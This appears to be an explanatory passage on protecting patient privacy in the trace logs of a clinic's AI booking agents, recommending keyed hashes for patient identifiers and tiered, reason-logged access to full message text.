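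Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers. Software combines the patient's number with a secret key and stores only the resulting code. The same patient always gets the same code, so an engineer can see that two failed bookings concern one person without learning who it is. An ordinary hash would give little protection, because anyone could compute the codes for all possible patient numbers and look for a match.

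The clinic should combine tiered and on-request access. Engineers would see the standard fields with coded patient numbers, and the full text would go to an encrypted store that the monitor can read but the other agents cannot. An alert would immediately give the manager access to the booking involved, since waiting for permission would prolong a leak. She could open any other booking by giving a reason, and a colleague would periodically check those reasons. The manager would therefore see the full message about Maria's heart, while an engineer looking at the same trace would see only that the records agent had written 45 tokens.
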